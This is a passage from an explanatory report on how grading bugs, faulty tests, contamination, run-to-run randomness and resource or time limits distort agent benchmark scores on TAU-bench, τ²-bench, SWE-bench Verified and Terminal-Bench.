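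A short test would have exposed the problem by grading an episode and then checking that the database was still as the agent left it. Chen built eight such checks and tried them on deliberately broken graders. They caught 54 of 57 cases in which the fault demonstrably changed the grader's behavior. Chen designed these faults, so the result doesn't show how many unknown errors the checks would find. The checks also failed to transfer to AppWorld, a second benchmark, because an outside program couldn't reconstruct the correct final state from the benchmark's logs.

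### Re-grading on τ²-bench

TAU-bench's successor, τ²-bench, avoids the contaminated database by running the agent's actions and the reference actions in separate, newly built environments. It also gives tools to the simulated customer. In a telecom task, for example, the customer may have to change a phone setting while the agent changes the account.

The project regularly corrects its grading code and tasks, and provides a command to re-grade old rollouts so that they remain comparable. Liu ran this command with several versions of the software and got three quite different outcomes.

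The developers handled a correction to the banking tasks well, announcing that scores from before and after release 1.0.1 were not comparable and publishing both sets. The correction still reordered 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 submissions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In the rollouts that Liu re-graded, the whole change came from the grading code. Someone who had copied the old ranking into a paper would have had no reason to suspect that it depended on the software version.

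Release 1.0.0 changed the success criteria of 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The changelog listed the corrections but included no warning about comparing scores. When Liu re-graded 800 old rollouts from four models, 77 results changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, which reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

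The telecom case was a bug in the re-grading command. τ²-bench has a solo mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer and uses the customer's tools itself. The command detects this mode by checking for one particular agent name. Four saved files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command built an environment without the customer's tools, and every action that needed one of them failed. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. A file with the expected agent name kept its original score, which confirms the cause.

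Liu calls the telecom error silent because the command still produced a score. But it also printed a warning for each failed action, and a drop from 99% to 17% would make most people check their setup. The airline changes are arguably more dangerous, because a model that loses 7 points just looks slightly worse, and the score gives no sign that someone has edited the tasks.

### The maintainers' response

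Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. On October 7, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three in its own data. The team also added notes to the leaderboard, stating that some costs are too high, that the Generalist's airline scores are lower bounds and not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, and that users of the saved records should remove the reference actions.

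As of November 3, HAL had not recalculated the costs, replaced the Generalist's scores or changed the downloadable records. The team had archived its code repository in July. A note on a web page helps new visitors, but people who downloaded the records earlier or find an old score in a paper may not see it. If HAL had shown the share of graded episodes beside each score, as Liu proposes, readers could have spotted the Generalist's problem themselves.

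The underlying causes also remained. By the same date, the maintainers of TAU-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports about their code, and a volunteer's fix for the solo-mode check was waiting for approval.

### Few tasks, many episodes

The small number of tasks limits what any of these scores can show about agents. Most airline results on HAL come from one run on 50 tasks, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of about 7 points. In Liu's comparison of o3, the Generalist trails by 11 points even after re-grading, but each score is based on about 40 episodes, so the standard error of the difference is also about 11 points.

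Re-grading doesn't add this kind of noise. HAL recorded 23 solved tasks as failures, and those are errors whatever the sample size. The uncertainty is about what would happen on other tasks. Pooling nine models reduces it less than it seems to, since they all attempted the same 41 tasks.

This effect is large in Chen's data. If the 4,320 episodes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 28.8-point drop would extend about 1.4 points in each direction. But the episodes cover only 30 tasks, and the drop varied greatly between tasks, with nine losing more than 40 points and one losing nothing. Chen therefore treated the task as the unit of analysis and got an interval from 18.8 to 38.8 points.

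## SWE-bench Verified: missing patches, faulty tests and repeated runs

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, ten times as many as TAU-bench's airline set, so chance has less influence on its scores. Until early 2026, AI companies routinely quoted these scores when they announced new models. But missing results, faulty tests and differences between runs can still change the scores by more than the gaps between leading agents.

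Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) that developers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the code as it was before their fix and has to write a patch, a list of lines to add and remove, without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if all of them pass.

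### From a patch to a percentage

A patch goes through six steps before it affects the published score:

1. The scaffold saves the patch in a file of predictions, together with the name of the task.
2. The harness starts a container with the right version of the project and applies the patch.
3. It runs the tests and saves everything they print.
4. A parser, which is a script that reads this log, works out which tests passed.
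5. The harness marks the task as resolved if all the required tests passed.
6. The leaderboard divides the number of resolved tasks by 500.

An evaluation can fail at almost every step. The agent may produce no patch or an empty one, the patch may not apply to the code, the container may not start, or the tests may time out. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* lists separate counts for several of these problems, but the headline score is a single percentage.

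The guide also warns that if a developer improves a patch and grades it again under the same run name, the harness returns the stored result for the old patch.

### Missing patches

Masters and colleagues compared two public results for the same version of GPT-4o, one using SWE-agent, a scaffold in which the model explores the code with tools, and the other using Agentless, which follows a more fixed procedure. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 if they are left out. The solved counts below are consistent with both gaps.

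| Missing patches | SWE-agent | Agentless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 116 of 500 = 23.2% | 194 of 500 = 38.8% | 15.6 points |
| Left out | 116 of 450 = 25.8% | 194 of 496 = 39.1% | 13.3 points |

The rule accounts for 2.3 points, or about 15% of the original gap. Agentless is clearly ahead either way, but leading agents are often much less than 2.3 points apart.

Counting a missing patch as a failure is usually the better rule, because a user who asked for a fix got nothing. Infrastructure failures may be an exception, but SWE-agent removes a prediction from its file both when a run crashes and when it reaches its cost limit, so the file alone doesn't show which happened.

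Masters and colleagues also claim that the official harness removes tasks with empty patches from the denominator, which is partly why they gave it the worst grade in their audit of failure handling. SWE-bench's documentation contradicts this. The *Frequently Asked Questions*, which they cite, only lists empty patches among the reported counts and doesn't mention removing them. The *Evaluation Guide* says that likely infrastructure failures "never remove anything from the total" either. The leaderboard score, "% Resolved", is the share of all 500 tasks that were resolved. The documentation may have changed since April 2026, when Masters and colleagues copied the code. But they counted missing patches as failures when they calculated their own 15.6-point gap, which they treat as the reported one.

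The FAQ could confuse readers because it defines "resolution rate" as the share of *submitted* tasks that an agent resolved. An empty patch counts as submitted, but a task without a prediction doesn't. Under this definition, SWE-agent's score in the table would be 25.8%. A harness can avoid the ambiguity by printing both numbers, as the one in AISBench's *SWEbench User Guide* does.

Evaluators also use different numbers of tasks. OpenAI's scores cover 477 tasks and those in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cover only the 484 that work on Epoch's infrastructure, so neither set is exactly comparable with scores on all 500.

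### One timeout in four harnesses

Masters and colleagues also describe how four programs that run or grade SWE-bench might handle a single timeout. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and solves 60 of the first 99. On the last task, the container times out while the tests are running.

| Program | Treatment of the last task, according to Masters and colleagues | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | Counts it as a failure | 60 of 100 = 60.0% |
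| Verifiers, a training library | May recover by trying again | Up to 61 of 100 = 61.0% |
| SWE-agent | Removes it from the predictions | 60 of 99 = 60.6% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Never saves the prediction | 60 of 99 = 60.6% |

They inferred this from the code, but the details they give don't fully support it. SWE-agent removes a prediction when the agent's run crashes or costs too much, which happens before grading starts, so the patch is already in the file if the tests time out later. mini-SWE-agent loses a prediction when someone interrupts the program from the keyboard, which is also different from a test timeout. Verifiers retries the step that fetches the test specification, which wouldn't necessarily help when the tests time out.

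One timeout probably wouldn't produce all of these scores, so the example is more useful as a list of places where a failed attempt can disappear. Even if a prediction is missing, the score becomes 60.6% only if someone divides by the number of submitted tasks.

In Verifiers, an error can also affect training. The library turns many errors into a reward of zero, then compares each attempt at a task with the average reward of its group. A zero caused by a broken container, for example, lowers that average and makes the other attempts look better than they were, which can change what the model learns from them.

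### Wrong patches that pass

The projects' developers wrote the hidden tests to check their own fixes, so the tests can miss mistakes in a different solution. In one task from seaborn, a plotting library, a curve-fitting function has to handle missing data in its inputs *x* and *y*. The original test covers only the case where both have gaps. A patch from an IBM agent passed this test but produced an error when only *x* had gaps.

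*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) searched for such cases by having GPT-4o write additional tests. When an agent's patch and the developers' fix behaved differently on a new test, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests were at fault. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong.

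They also repaired the parser. Some tests print their name and their result on separate lines, and in one case the parser mistook the comment "Regression for #9362" for the test's name. Errors like this affected the lists of required tests for 271 tasks. With the repaired parser and corrected lists, 79 patches that had passed turned out to be wrong.

Together, the two corrections exposed 169 wrong patches on the December 2024 leaderboard. That averaged fewer than four for each of the 45 entries with available patches, but it changed the rank of 11 of them (24.4%). Amazon's agent, in first place, lost 7 solved tasks and fell from 55.0% to 53.6%. Second-placed devlo lost 3 and fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, leaving the two tied for first. Two other agents that had been tied at 50.0% ended up one task apart.

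This result is the source of a frequently repeated figure, which Zhu gives in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* as "24% rank changes in the leaderboard top 50". The 24% is 11 of 45, and a change of rank can mean a difference of a single task.

Newer tests suggest a much larger problem. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) checked the top 30 entries as of September 1, 2026, against a stricter set of tests called SWE-ABS. The median agent lost 17.7% of its passing patches, and the losses ranged from 10.8% to 23.2%. At the median rate, a score of 78% would drop to about 64%. In the earlier study, Amazon's agent lost only 7 of its 275 passes (2.5%).

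It is unclear how much of this difference comes from better tests and how much from newer agents. Some of the new tests could also be too strict. Dong and colleagues treat the SWE-ABS verdicts as correct, so their analysis can't show whether the tests are too strict.

### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly to remove tasks with this fault. Experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, with three people on each, and OpenAI kept 500. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and contamination, meaning that models had seen tasks or solutions during training.

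For the first reason, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the sample, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one issue asks the code checker pylint to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions. A working patch that uses another name fails.
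- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for something that the issue didn't ask for. The developers of the mathematics library sympy had fixed three problems at once, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.
- Another 7 tasks had other flaws.

OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500. The tasks OpenAI didn't audit may include more flawed ones, but tasks that o3 solved every time are unlikely to have tests that reject most correct solutions.

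Agents have solved some of the tasks that OpenAI lists as flawed. The ten leading agents in the study by Dong and colleagues together solved 91% of all tasks, or about 455. Only 418 tasks are outside OpenAI's list, so the agents must have solved at least 35 or so of those on it. The flawed tasks therefore don't impose a ceiling of 83.6%, which would have made slow progress unsurprising when the best score was 80.9%.

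Contamination can help a model pass tests that require details missing from the issue. In a task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, varying its approach over 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some solutions or task descriptions, in some cases word for word.

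The evidence that models had seen some of the tasks is strong, but the evidence on how much this raised their scores is weaker, because OpenAI gives no estimate in percentage points. A model may remember a fix that it could also have worked out itself. OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world ability therefore goes somewhat further than its audit supports, although the audit justifies distrust of small gains among the highest scores.

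### The successors

As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates the withdrawal to July 2026.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the code investigated these, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

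Most of the flaws were familiar, such as tests that demand unstated details. But the engineers found that in 9.4% of all tasks the main problem was weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. Weak tests raise scores while overly strict tests lower them, so the audit doesn't show whether 80.3% is too high or too low. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI hasn't published its verdicts on individual tasks. Other evaluators therefore can't simply remove the broken tasks and recalculate their scores.

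No benchmark has clearly replaced SWE-bench Verified. Dong and colleagues examined the reports that seven AI companies published with 57 flagship models, and the last report to include it appeared in April 2026. SWE-bench still runs several leaderboards, including a multilingual one with 300 tasks in nine programming languages, but Ganhotra notes that Anthropic's checks found signs of memorization there too. Companies increasingly add results from internal coding benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. OpenAI now hopes experienced developers will write new tasks for testing models instead of adapting old issues.

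### Ten runs of the same agent

Most published SWE-bench scores come from one attempt at each task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much such a score depends on luck. They tested three open models with two scaffolds at two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. The table shows some of the results.

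| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Average | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 61.8% to 65.0% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% to 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% to 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% to 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% to 25.2% |

In each of the 12 combinations, the best and worst of ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. This range somewhat exaggerates the typical error because it compares the luckiest run with the unluckiest. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. A team that ran the same agent twice and called the second run a new version would see a change of more than 2 points about a third of the time.

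Results on individual tasks vary more between runs than the total score does, because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out in the total. With the R2E-Gym scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It would solve 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

*SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced the scaffold of the same name, reports a similar pattern from six earlier runs with GPT-4 on a 300-task version of the benchmark. It describes the variation in the average score as relatively low. Scores ranged from 17.3% to 18.7%, although the six runs together solved 32.7% of the tasks. The spread therefore depends on the agent and the tasks, and a standard deviation of 1.5 points does not apply to every evaluation.

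The standard deviation between runs may be slightly lower for today's best agents. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the agents at the top of SWE-bench Verified solve the same 285 tasks and fail the same 51. If these results never changed between runs, only the other 164 tasks could vary. Even if an agent had a 50% chance of solving each of those, the standard deviation would be √(164 × 0.25)/500, or about 1.3 points.

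Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs a comparison needs. Their numbers follow from a standard formula for the runs per agent:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the improvement to detect. The two constants correspond to a significance threshold of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For σ = 1.5 and δ = 2 points, the result is 8.8, so each agent needs nine runs. Detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36 runs per agent, and detecting one of 5 points takes two.

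These calculations apply to performance on the same 500 tasks. Performance on other tasks of the same kind is less certain. For a score of 50%, one run has a standard error of 2.2 points, only part of which comes from variation between runs. Averaging ten runs reduces that part from 1.5 to about 0.5 points, but the total falls only to about 1.7 because every run uses the same 500 tasks.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't fix the outcome

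At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, but in experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, scores still varied about as much as at the usual settings.

One reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. In a typical program, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order of the sums inside a language model can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server processes at the same time. The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first.

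Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two texts then tend to diverge. The effect is stronger with agents, as in reinforcement learning, because the text also determines which tools the agent uses and what it finds out.

In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django's Paginator class works. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. This is one pair of runs, and the first might have recovered from its narrow search, but it shows that a trivial difference in wording can precede opposite results.

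Setting the temperature to 0 mostly delays the point at which repeated runs diverge. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56, which is still very early in a long rollout. The agent's average score also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for reproducibility may therefore get a score that is just as noisy, and for a weaker agent than the one people use.

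### Which comparisons are safe

Repeated runs don't remove the systematic errors that faulty tests cause. Dong and colleagues compared these errors with the gaps between neighboring agents on the leaderboard, which are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points, or one or two tasks. The share of passing patches that the stricter tests reject differs between agents by about 2 points, beyond what chance would explain.

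Re-grading with the stricter tests reversed 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs that had not been tied. About 8 pairs also switched places when Dong and colleagues removed the same share of passes at random, so the order of neighbors is mostly noise, both before and after the correction. The stricter tests still helped distinguish larger groups of agents. Before the correction, 23 of the top 30 agents were statistically indistinguishable from the leader, and afterward only five were.

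In September 2024, the top ten agents were spread over 19.2 points and formed three distinct groups. Two years later, the top ten were within 3.6 points of each other, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. The statistical test that Dong and colleagues used has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points. A gap of that size between two entries is therefore reasonably good evidence of a real difference on this benchmark, but a gap of 1 or 2 points between single runs is not. Two agents may still differ in ability even if the test finds no significant difference.

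The gaps between scores also depend on the mix of tasks. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) recalculates the top ten's scores so that each of the 12 projects has equal weight. This changed the gap by at least 2 points for 31 of the 45 pairs, and by at least 5 points for seven of them. A company whose code has little in common with the most heavily represented projects has no particular reason to prefer the original weighting.

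Comparisons between models also need the same scaffold. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with nano-agent but only 34.9% with R2E-Gym. *Coding Agents Have Converged* finds that a single model's scores on the leaderboard can differ by up to 29.8 points, more than the whole spread of the top 30 entries. Scaffolds rank differently for different models, so subtracting a fixed amount for each scaffold doesn't make scores comparable. The main leaderboard mixes simple agents with systems that make several attempts and choose among them. SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard is better for comparing models because it runs them all with mini-SWE-agent.

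Large differences measured under matching conditions are fairly reliable. With nano-agent, Devstral-2 led DeepSWE-preview by 32 points over ten runs each, far more than chance could produce. Several runs can also show that a change improved an agent by 3 points on these 500 tasks, as long as the change didn't just produce more of the wrong patches that the tests accept. But contamination can affect even a large gap between models. If one model saw more of the solutions during training, it may keep its lead in every rerun but lose it on new code.

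## Terminal-Bench: time and memory limits

Two evaluators can run the same model with the same scaffold on the same tasks and still get different scores if one gives the agent more memory or time. Much of the evidence for this comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute released in May 2025. It tests agents on command-line tasks such as configuring networks, analyzing data and dealing with security vulnerabilities.

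Epoch AI describes a task as a folder with an instruction, a container and a test script. Each task also has a reference solution and limits on time, processor cores and memory. In version 2.0, task contributors set these limits based on their own use. The headline score is usually an average over several runs of the whole set.

When the agent stops or runs out of time, the harness tests whatever the agent left in the container, so an attempt that times out can still pass. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) found that 11.8% of the graded attempts that timed out had passed.

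### Guaranteed memory and the kill limit

When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on Google's cloud service, the scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because containers broke. Anthropic traced the mismatch to how its setup and the leaderboard's enforced the same resource specification.

The software that runs containers uses two memory settings for each one. The guaranteed allocation is the amount it reserves in advance, and the kill limit is the amount at which it shuts the container down. A container can use more than its guaranteed allocation, up to the kill limit, if memory is free.

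Suppose a task specifies 2 GB of memory, and the agent starts a program that usually needs 1.8 GB but briefly needs 2.2 GB while unpacking a file. If the guaranteed memory and the kill limit are both 2 GB, the container is killed at that peak and the attempt ends. With a kill limit of 6 GB, the program finishes. Anthropic had set both numbers to the specified value, while the company that hosts containers for the leaderboard let programs exceed it temporarily. The specification gave only one number per task, so it didn't settle which setup was right.

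### Six resource settings

Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six settings, from strict enforcement of the specification (1×) to no limit. It used the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. The table shows the three settings for which Anthropic gives failure rates.

| Resources | Infrastructure failures | Change in score from 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1×, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| 3× | 2.1% | About +2 points (*p* = 0.40) |
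| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (*p* < 0.01) |

Between 1× and 3×, infrastructure failures fell by 3.7 percentage points, but the score rose by only about 2 points, which could easily be chance. Most attempts that crashed at 1× would have failed anyway, because the agent was pursuing an approach that wasn't going to work when it hit the memory limit.

Beyond 3×, failures fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, those attempts would explain less than half of the rise. The rest must come from attempts that hadn't crashed at 3×. With more memory, the agent could install large libraries and run programs and tests that need a lot of memory, so it solved tasks it couldn't solve before.

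One task, bn-fit-modify, requires fitting a Bayesian network, which describes how several variables depend on one another. Some models first install the usual Python packages for data science. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any solution code. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The memory limit therefore affects which approach scores higher.

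The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of the benchmark's problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. That is still several times the usual gap between adjacent entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. On Terminal-Bench, the effect was in the same direction for other Anthropic models, but the company hasn't rigorously tested models from other developers.

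Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both numbers for each task. They should be far enough apart to allow short peaks in resource use, but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For version 2.0, it suggests a kill limit of three times the specification. The *p*-value of 0.40 doesn't prove that this limit leaves scores unchanged, because a real gain of a point or two could have produced the same result. Anthropic also advises being skeptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

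### Defects in 28 of 89 tasks

Some tasks also became harder or impossible after their release. One task in the first version of Terminal-Bench was to download a YouTube video, but YouTube kept changing its protections against bots, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next (Merrill and Shaw, 2025, *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*). Version 2.0, which replaced the first version in November 2025, went through much more checking by people and language models.

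Buchanan and colleagues nevertheless found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks (31%). They had AI agents gather user reports, task files and old rollouts and propose repairs, which the benchmark's maintainers reviewed. Some tasks had more than one defect. In 16 tasks, the instruction and the tests disagreed. Another 12 had broken because something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed. In 8 tasks, the container or its resources were inadequate. Repairs for resource problems generally gave the reference solution and the tests at least 1.5 times the resources they needed.

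The repaired tasks became version 2.1 in May 2026. The table shows the average success rates for the five tasks with the largest gains and the one with the largest loss.

| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |
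| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |

In the first five tasks, agents had often produced valid solutions that the old version didn't count. In overfull-hbox, a faulty container had left the tests with no correct answer to compare against, so they accepted wrong output. The changes in all 28 tasks together add about 4.2 points to an average agent's score on the benchmark, and the five large gains alone add 3.4.

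Some agents' scores changed much more than the average. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions, and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points and rose three places. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the repaired version, probably because most of the repaired tasks were hard and these agents rarely solve such tasks.

The ranking as a whole hardly changed. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical, was 0.958 (95% confidence interval 0.881 to 0.979). But the 19 agents differ widely in ability, and corrections of a few points can't reorder agents that are 30 points apart. The high correlation is therefore only weak evidence that agents with similar scores kept their order. Some of the changes in rank may also be due to chance, since the two sets of scores came from separate runs.

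The Chinese AI company Z.ai had already published its own corrected version of the benchmark and reported that repairs to the containers alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Where an instruction and a test did not match, Z.ai rewrote the instruction to state what the test checks, while the maintainers of version 2.1 more often changed the test to accept any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues prefer changing the test because spelling out what it checks can give away part of the solution.

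The records of the repairs also differ in places. The release announcement from Terminal-Bench (2026) lists nine tasks broken by outside changes, while the paper lists 12. For the query-optimize task, the announcement describes a conflict between two database languages, but the paper describes an unstated rule that the database file must not change.

### Version 4.0 and its numbering

Version 3.0 followed in July 2026 with 74 new, harder tasks. The best models solved about 34% of them. According to the Terminal-Bench announcement, the harness now saves the agent's output and grades it in a separate container, so the maintainers can re-grade it later with corrected tests. The agent's instructions also include its time limit.

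Agents were still failing some tasks because the limits were too tight, a reviewer for the benchmark writes in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026). For version 4.0, released in August, the maintainers followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing settings that wouldn't affect the scores. Every task now has the same eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also removed eight tasks and repaired 19, according to Terminal-Bench.

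They called the result 4.0 instead of 3.1 because the version number now indicates what has to happen to existing results:

- **Rerun.** The first number goes up when a change affects what the agent works with, such as a new task, a reworded instruction or a different time limit. Old attempts no longer count.
- **Regrade.** The second number goes up when only the grader changes, for example because a test was too strict. The harness applies the new grader to the saved output.
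- **Reuse.** The third number goes up for changes that shouldn't affect scores, such as corrected documentation.

Each task has its own version number, and the benchmark's version number increases by the largest step that any of its tasks took. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* explains that an update therefore requires new runs only for the tasks that need them, which makes corrections much cheaper. The version numbers also warn readers not to compare results across versions, a warning τ²-bench did not give for its airline tasks.

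The change from version 3.0 to 4.0 shows why that warning matters. On 3.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%. On 4.0, GPT-5.6 Sol has 37.3% and Fable 5 has 44.5%, according to the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page, so a near tie became a 7-point lead for Fable 5. Removing eight tasks can't account for most of Fable 5's gain. Even if it had failed all eight, its old score on the other 66 would be only 37.9%. The rest of the gain could come from longer limits, more memory, repaired tasks, chance or different reasoning settings, and the published scores aren't enough to separate these causes.

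The numbering also depends on the maintainers' judgment about what affects scores. For example, they count fixing the version of a software package as "reuse", which is correct only if earlier attempts ran with that version or one that behaves the same way. Version 4.0 also still has faulty graders. *Veritas* (2026) tested the official graders with deliberately damaged solutions and found that the graders for 6 of the 66 tasks accepted a defective output. Since only the graders are at fault, the maintainers could correct the scores by re-grading.

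### Is a time limit part of the test?

Terminal-Bench's maintainers once took a firm view against longer time limits. In September 2025 they withdrew an entry from the company OpenBlock Labs that had seemed to qualify for first place. OpenBlock Labs had given its agent 30 minutes for every task, which lengthened the limit for 75 of the 80 tasks. Most tasks allowed only five minutes. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) compares the agent to a student who gets extra time in an exam. OpenBlock Labs reran its agent with the correct limits and took first place again, so it hadn't needed the extra time to lead.

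The exam comparison supports giving everyone the same limit, but not any particular length. The better argument for a tight limit is that speed matters to users. Someone whose website is down cares whether a repair takes five minutes or five hours. A tight limit also rewards an agent that finds a direct solution over one that tries everything.

Elapsed time is a poor measure of the agent's efficiency, however, because it also depends on how fast the provider's servers generate text. Anthropic notes in its report on the model Claude Mythos Preview that an agent on a slower server completes fewer steps before time runs out. Anthropic has also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, though it hasn't measured the effect. Under a tight limit, a company could raise its model's score by buying faster hardware, which would benefit users but wouldn't make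 the model better at solving the tasks.

Buchanan and colleagues measured how much the limits matter by extending them up to 32-fold. At the standard limits of version 2.1, OpenAI's scaffold Codex led Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold, by about 20 points with GPT-5.4. Most of Codex's lead came from speed rather than a better ability to solve the tasks, since the longer limits closed most of the gap. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

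At the standard limits, timeouts made up more than half of all failed attempts. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code, though each scaffold ran with different models. These figures exclude infrastructure failures, which made up about 27% of the original attempts. Given extra time, smaller open models such as Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 leveled off well below the best models, though the Qwen models still had some timeouts at the longest limits.

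Anthropic's results fit this pattern but are harder to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on version 2.0. With four-hour limits and the repairs from version 2.1, it scored 92.1%, while GPT-5.4 with Codex rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. Anthropic made both changes together, so it isn't possible to tell from these scores how much of the gain came from the extra time. The same report also lists OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.4 on version 2.0, which is 75.1% with a specialized scaffold. A score of 75% for GPT-5.4 could therefore refer to either of two quite different tests.

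If the aim is to measure whether an agent can do the work at all, the evidence favors a generous time limit, with speed and cost reported separately. A single score under a tight limit doesn't show whether a failing agent is slow or incapable. Version 4.0 comes close to this approach. On its leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both have 58.2%, but the full run cost about $3,300 with Astra and $600 with Sol. Even eight hours isn't enough for every model. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time, and it used 21.6 billion tokens, more than three times as many as the much more successful Claude Opus 5.

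A tight limit makes sense when it matches a real deadline. An evaluator with saved timings from attempts under an eight-hour limit can count how many finished within 20 minutes, but that count only roughly estimates the score under a 20-minute limit. An agent told it has 20 minutes may choose a quicker approach from the start, much as the simulated robot in Hopper learned to throw itself forward when told its time was almost up.

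## Speed claims: where the clock starts and stops

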